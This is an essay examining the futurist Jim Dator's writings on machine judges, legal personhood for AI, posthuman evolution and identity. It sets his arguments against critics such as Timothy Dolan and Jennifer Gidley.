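Dator wrote often about courts, and in at least one essay he dealt directly with machines in them. "When Courts Are Overgrown with Grass", published in *Futures* in 2000, discusses the same five roles of a court system that Sugimoto's handbook had used in 1981: a branch of government, a part of the legal system, a forum for disputes, a public agency and an institution in a changing society. Dator considers the duty of courts to protect future generations, "the end of authority" and the growing use of artificial intelligence in formal adjudication. He closes with a time when grass has grown over the courts. "Judicial Governance of the Long Blur" appeared in the same journal in January 2001, but its title does not show whether he wanted machines to judge.

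In a 1993 forecast recorded by Elon University, Dator describes a trial in which the defendant is at home in Auckland, his lawyer is in Beijing, the prosecutor is in Paris, and some of the witnesses are on the Moon. The forecast is about distance, not machine judgment. His clearest support for machine decisions is in his 1970 address and his Rabat talk rather than in his writing on courts.

McNally and Inayatullah describe how machines might take over judging. Judges would first use computers to find precedents. Later, lawyers would enter the facts and the computer would decide the case, and human judges would be needed mainly for appeals. They cite a method that the law professor Anthony D'Amato described in 1977. A program takes the facts of many past cases and records each result as +1 if the plaintiff won and −1 if the defendant won. It uses regression, a statistical technique, to estimate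 how much each fact counted toward the result. It then checks whether the facts of a new case are closer to those of the cases plaintiffs won or those they lost.

A judge of this kind would repeat the mistakes of past judges. If they had been harsher on poor defendants, the program would learn to be harsher too, as long as it had some fact associated with poverty. It would be especially bad at recognizing new kinds of rights, because by Stone's account every extension of rights has needed somebody to break with the pattern. The first lawsuit by a robot over its own injuries would resemble the many cases in which courts had treated machines as property, so the program would rule against the robot.

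McNally and Inayatullah see part of this problem. They say that fairness is political and that computers would at first shift power from judges to programmers, though they think machines might eventually produce new solutions of their own. They also suggest that the "magic" and authority of a robot judge might increase public trust in the courts. This deserves more concern than they seem to have given it, because a court can gain trust that way without becoming fairer.

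Hawaii's courts have so far moved more cautiously. A committee on artificial intelligence and the courts has existed since 2024, and a University of Hawaii computer scientist helped create a chatbot that guides residents through the court system, according to PBS Hawaii.

### Are machines the wrong kind of thing?

Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale argued in 2024 that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. If they are correct, the comparison of robots with slaves and women fails, because leaving a robot without rights wrongs nobody.

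Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) give the best reply in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They argue that there could be artificial beings that do not differ from humans in any morally relevant way, and that such beings would deserve similar moral consideration. Humans would probably owe them more, not less, for having made them, much as parents owe more to their own children than to strangers.

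I find it hard to see how one could accept that such beings are possible and still deny them consideration.

Anyone who does accept it still has to ask whether a real machine could be like that, and how people would know. Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument does not show that any existing machine qualifies, and a convincing conversation proves little, as ELIZA showed.

The law could give robots rights without settling whether they can feel, because it already gives rights to things that feel nothing. Harris notes that American law has treated companies and ships as persons for some purposes since at least the 19th century. Legal personhood, the status that lets an entity hold rights and duties, can be just a convenience for the people who deal with that entity. So even if machines are the wrong kind of thing to have moral rights, that may not settle whether they can have legal ones.

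But if personhood is granted for convenience, it matters who benefits. The lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed "electronic personalities" in 1994 partly to shield human beings from certain kinds of liability. The manufacturer of the robot guard would want the same protection. A careless company could benefit from owning a robot that had legal duties but no money to pay damages. Lawmakers could address this by keeping the manufacturer liable or by requiring insurance, but personhood would then be less useful to the companies that McNally and Inayatullah expected to push for it.

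Lawmakers have mostly moved away from the idea. The European Union dropped "electronic personhood" from later proposals after mostly negative assessments, according to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay that argues against personhood for AI. In the United States, Idaho banned personhood for artificial intelligence by law in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. McNally and Inayatullah's forecast still has until 2038 to come true, but those two states would first have to repeal or amend their laws for it to come true there.

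## What would become of human beings?

Dator thinks present-day humans are a brief stage in a much longer evolution, and that some mixture of people, machines and engineered organisms will come next. So he does not assume, as people arguing about robot rights usually do, that human beings will be around to grant or refuse those rights. He also wants this change to happen. In *Sardar, Islam, Normal, Post Normal, Identity, and I*, an essay comparing himself with the scholar Ziauddin Sardar, Dator (2022) describes himself as a "human becoming who yearns to become posthuman". By "human becoming" he means a person who is always changing and has no fixed identity.

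### Tools that change their makers

Dator wrote in a 2025 essay that "all technology is mutative," meaning that people who adopt a technology become different people, whether or not they intended to. The essay appeared in *Being Human in 2035*, a collection of experts' forecasts from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. He counts the know-how and organization around a device as part of the technology. In his view, writing, religion, schools, governments and the mass media have together changed the species at least as much as AI has so far. He adds that there is no "better" or "worse" in this evolution.

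The idea comes from a sentence Dator credits to the media theorist Marshall McLuhan: "We shape our tools, and thereafter our tools shape us." In a 1995 speech recorded by Elon University, he called it accurate for all of human history and prehistory, and for the future. In *Mutative Media*, Dator, Sweeney and Yee (2015) traced how communication technologies from speech onwards shifted political power. In the preface, they ask whether people will soon be "part artilect, part human", programming their own internal software and downloading information from their friends. They also ask whether climate change will leave people unable to feed themselves.

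The word "mutative" covers two very different kinds of change. Writing transformed what people can do, but the children of literate parents still have to learn to read. Dator noted in his Turku speech that human genes have hardly changed since the species began. Genetic engineering, by contrast, would change the children themselves, and an artilect would not need human parents. We can learn little about this second kind of change from thousands of years of the first.

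### From eyeglasses to artilects

Dator tries to connect the two in his latest essay. It appears in *Closing Thoughts*, the final chapter of the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), which came out on 2 April 2026. He lays out a history of reproduction, inspired by George Lock Land's book *Grow or Die*:

- Between 3.5 and 4 billion years ago, crystals and blue-green algae copied themselves unchanged.
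- Two billion years ago, single cells such as amoebae were dividing.
- A billion years ago, sexual reproduction began to produce offspring that differed from their parents.
- Humans added clothes, houses, eyeglasses, artificial limbs and organ transplants.
- They also engaged in "genetic engineering", which Dator starts with marriage and incest rules 200,000 years ago and continues through farming to Dolly, the cloned sheep. Clones, chimeras and posthumans may follow soon.
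- Electronics and computers lead to artificial life, independent artificial intelligence and many varieties of post-*Homo sapiens*.

Dator concludes that most new modes of reproduction in the last 15,000 years have been artificial, and that humans have long been turning into cyborgs who live in artificial environments.

The second conclusion is easier to accept than the first. A person with glasses, a pacemaker and a heated house depends on artificial things to live as they do. But eyeglasses don't reproduce people, and computers are made in factories. In Turku, Dator quoted the writer Manuel DeLanda's suggestion that humans might be "insects pollinating machines" that have no reproductive organs of their own yet. If so, machines could multiply with human help before they can copy themselves. But plants that come to pollinate themselves tend to offer insects less nectar, and machines that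 can copy themselves might likewise offer people less.

The last step in the list depends on what Dator calls his strong view of AI, that an artilect can do anything a human can do. He has held this view since the 1960s. While Dator was at Virginia Tech, the mathematician I. J. Good showed him a paper on the first "ultraintelligent machine", and Dator's students wrote essays about governments run by computers. He thinks people overlook AI's progress because they keep changing what counts as intelligence, and he likes the definition of intelligence as "whatever machines can't do yet".

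### Robots as the new outsiders

Dator began connecting machines with human identity well before his book on the subject. *Futures of Identity, Racism, and Diversity* (Dator, 2004), a paper based on a talk in Mexico City, divides the future into continuities, cycles and novelties. For most of history, he says, about 80 percent of what lay ahead was continuous with the past, 15 percent was cyclical and at most 5 percent was new. He believes that 80 percent may now be new and only 5 percent continuous. These figures are his assumption after years in the field, not the result of a count.

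Racism is one of the things Dator expects to continue. He thinks loyalty to one's own group and suspicion of outsiders are partly biological, so they will last as long as human biology stays as it is, but who counts as an outsider will change. People already grow fond of machines, as the owners of Tamagotchis did with electronic pets that "died" if neglected. Yet most people treat technology as a "dumb slave", much as they have treated other human beings. Dator's reply to anyone who thinks discussing robots trivializes racism is that this reaction may itself be racism, towards "the newest and currently most helpless and dependent kids on the block".

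But elsewhere in the paper, Dator doesn't describe artificial intelligences as helpless. He says that humans are inevitably creating entities that will exceed their mental, behavioural and emotional abilities in many ways. Some artificial intelligences, he adds, might reject any "contamination" from biology, which they would see as a mere way-station. Someone who took this description seriously could reasonably fear such machines.

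Dator ends by urging people to love and respect their robots and clones, so that the robots and clones will see that people deserve the same. The advice is kind, but it assumes that the machines will care what people deserve, and he gives no reason to expect that.

### The argument of *Beyond Identities*

If loyalty to one's own kind leads to racism, one remedy is to stop building the self around one's kind. Dator (2022), in *Beyond Identities*, argues for this at book length. His argument has three parts:

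1. People change throughout their lives, so nobody needs a fixed cultural, ethnic or biological identity in order to have an authentic self.
2. Intelligence is not confined to human beings, since animals, plants, fungi and machines can have it too.
3. People should therefore welcome their evolution from *Homo sapiens* into many varieties of intelligence, on Earth and throughout the cosmos.

On the opening page of his book, Dator calls identity derived from the past "pathologically destructive" and blames it for much misery and violence. He says people must derive their identity from the future instead. Wagner, a longtime editor of *The Futurist*, quotes this page in the review *On Becoming*. In the chapter *Identity, More or Less*, Dator describes identity as a fairly new concept and prefers "fluid, futures-oriented identities".

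His examples begin with conventional studies of identity and the Confucian idea of human becomings. He then turns to people with apotemnophilia, who want a healthy limb amputated, and biohackers, who modify their own bodies without professional help. He ends with cyborgs, artilects and hive minds, in which many minds would work as one. Wagner adds migrants, disabled people and transsexual people, and says that some of these pioneers may be better suited to life off Earth than the homogeneous astronauts of the past.

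The essay on Sardar shows how personal this is. Dator grew up in the segregated American South, where three women raised him and some of his friends' fathers marched with the Ku Klux Klan. He never felt any affinity with white culture or any curiosity about his ancestry. When his mother told him late in her life that Ernest Dator was not his biological father, he had no wish to find his biological father's family. He says that people whose identity diminishes them can accept it, raise its reputation, pass as members of the dominant class, or, as he prefers, reject the whole idea of assigned identity "and have the courage to be".

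He acknowledges the limits of this choice, admitting that he has "no doubt clung to white privilege" when others saw him as white and it was useful to him. Police officers or employers may also keep treating a person according to an assigned identity that the person has rejected.

Dator makes a good case against ranking people by ancestry, but that case doesn't extend to posthumans. A migrant who takes on a new nationality still exists to remember the old one and enjoy the new, and a biohacker still exists after getting an implant. If artilects replace humanity, though, no human being will have become an artilect, just as a retired worker doesn't become the machine that took over the job. A hive mind is an even odder example for a book about freedom from imposed identities, because it might leave no individual to be free.

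Dator's phrase "weirding worlds", from the book, was still in use in December 2025, when it appeared in the full title of *To be or to Become?*, a five-page piece in *World Futures Review*. The piece's online listing leaves the authors' names blank, so it is unclear whether Dator wrote it.

### "My money is still on evolution"

In the 2025 Elon essay, Dator calls AI and human intelligence "fleeting fancy steps in an ongoing evolutionary waltz". He thinks AI is rapidly becoming its own mode of consciousness and decision-making, and that people should neither ignore nor fear it "but embrace it". Most current discussion bores him because people had the same arguments decades ago. But he also thinks climate change and other current pressures might stop AI's development or push it in unimaginable directions, and that under authoritarian governments it "may never have a chance" against human fantasies.

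Researchers in basal cognition study how cells and simple organisms sense and solve problems without brains. Dator also suspects that their work may sweep today's ideas about both human and artificial intelligence "into the rubbish bin of history". In 2026 he says that scientists have found intelligence in everything alive. This supports his claim that humans are not unique. But if even grass is intelligent, intelligence is already common, so intelligence alone is a poor reason to welcome future beings.

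In the 2026 essay, Dator also jokes about protest, imagining blue-green algae organizing against amoebae, and amoebae later denouncing sexual reproduction as disgusting and contrary to God. He says farmers and hunters really did fight, so "modern protest about artificial intelligence is nothing new". He does worry that developers trained AI on fiction, ideology and theology as well as science. He thinks AI invents things because humans do, and blames "humanists, artists and con men" rather than the scientists. This understates the scientists' responsibility, since developers chose the training material. A model trained only on true sentences could also combine them into false ones.

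Most of his fellow contributors were more worried. Elon News Network's *Elon University report urges institutions to lead response to AI's growing impact* (2026) reports 386 responses and describes the main danger as people slowly losing control and relying too heavily on AI for decisions. Dator thinks people became deeply dependent on machines long ago, and that modern society would have collapsed without them.

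Dator opens the essay with his usual warning against predicting a single future, but he forecasts conflict between those who accept the changes and those who don't. He says that change will persist either way, though war, climate change or plagues could stop it. "But my money is still on evolution," he writes, and he expects *Homo sapiens* to become something else, which will leave Earth and change again.

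### Does change deserve a welcome?

Dator's two Elon essays are in tension. If nothing in evolution is better or worse, evolution gives people no more reason to embrace AI than to resist it, so the advice to embrace it must rest on some view of what is good. In 2026 he gives part of that view when he urges people to try to create "better" futures for everyone and to take responsibility by "consciously striving to govern evolution", an idea from the writer Walter Truett Anderson. Governing evolution sometimes requires refusing changes, but Dator doesn't say which ones people should refuse.

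We can't settle the matter by looking at how people came through past changes either. In the Sardar essay, Dator mentions a business video in which Joel Barker tells viewers not to fear the future, because their ancestors lived through extraordinary changes and turned out all right. Dator answers that "they, and we, did NOT turn out 'all right'". Jaak Tepandi, an Estonian computer scientist whose essay appears just before Dator's in the 2026 report, writes that adapting to new things mostly made humanity stronger in the past, but that this may no longer be so with AI.

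The imaginary protesters may even have been right. The oxygen that blue-green algae began to release probably killed many microbes that could not tolerate it. The hunters also had a good case if, as Dator said in Rabat, farming helped to ruin nature's abundance.

A history of change also doesn't show that people chose it, and Dator grants that much of it was unintentional. He recalls talking to Sardar about robots in the early 1980s and being surprised that Sardar didn't dismiss artilects as a Western fantasy. Dator says Sardar "might well have argued" that they extend Western colonialism. He doesn't answer that charge, although it bears on who gets to decide what humanity becomes.

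Timothy Dolan raises the same problem in a 2024 review of *Beyond Identities* for the Journal of Futures Studies. Dolan wrote his dissertation under Dator and admires the book. But he recalls that intellectuals and doctors once embraced eugenics, and that people sterilized the disabled because they believed it would improve the species. He warns futurists that they too can "confuse their preferred futures as best for the rest".

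Dator discusses human extinction, but seldom as something AI might cause; in Turku he blamed conflict between cultures. In 2004 he wrote that he was not sure humans could survive the futures they were creating, or even that they should, because their technological power so far exceeds their ethical abilities. If he is right about those abilities, that is a reason to be careful about humanity's successors, since humans will design them. He cites the warnings of Bill Joy and Martin Rees in the same paper, but replies only that biological engineering would be hard to stop because much of it can be done "in your kitchen".

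Dator worries less about losing control. He wrote in 2004 that people increasingly have to follow machines' decisions without question, and that when they try to override one, they find it is the decision they would have reached with more "time, patience and sense". He gives no evidence for this and leaves out the cases where the machine is wrong. Good was more careful in his paper, which according to Dator contains almost everything people say about AI today. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

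Unequal access gets even less attention. Neither Elon essay mentions who could afford to become posthuman. Dolan does, and he thinks fair distribution matters more than suppressing the technology. He worries that governments could create "super-soldiers" or that a small elite could keep enhancement for itself, and he suggests international controls like those on nuclear weapons. Both he and Dator expect many people to opt out, but Dator doesn't say what kind of life they would have among beings who can outthink them.

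### Gidley's human-centred alternative

The psychologist and futurist Jennifer Gidley, who was president of the World Futures Studies Federation from 2009 to 2017, rejects the posthuman goal altogether. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Contrasting Human Futures* (2017), she contrasts "human-centred" futures, in which people develop through education, culture and spiritual growth while caring for the Earth, with "technotopian" ones, in which they enhance themselves with machines and genetic engineering. She calls the technotopian ambition "anti-human and anti-evolutionary", though she says she is oversimplifying to make her point.

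Gidley's main target is Ray Kurzweil, and she does not name Dator. She accuses people like Kurzweil of believing that technology drives society and its values. Part of this criticism also applies to Dator, because he often writes as though change will continue whatever people want. But he also asks people to govern their evolution, and he would reject her line between natural and technological development because he thinks people crossed it when they began wearing clothes.

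Her technical claims have aged badly. Five years before ChatGPT came out, she called machine superintelligence "a science fiction concept" and thought enthusiasm for AI might be about to collapse again. She also argues that humans have great unused powers, relying on a collection of 10,000 studies of "supernormal" people, including mystics and martial artists, but stories about mystics are weak evidence for that.

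Gidley's objection doesn't depend on those claims, however. She also quotes McLuhan, but for his warning that every extension of human abilities is also an amputation. People with cars stop walking to the shops, and people with navigation on their phones can't find their way without it. Dator would probably agree that this happens, but he and Gidley disagree about whether the loss matters. As long as he holds that evolution has no better or worse, he has no grounds for telling her that the loss doesn't matter.
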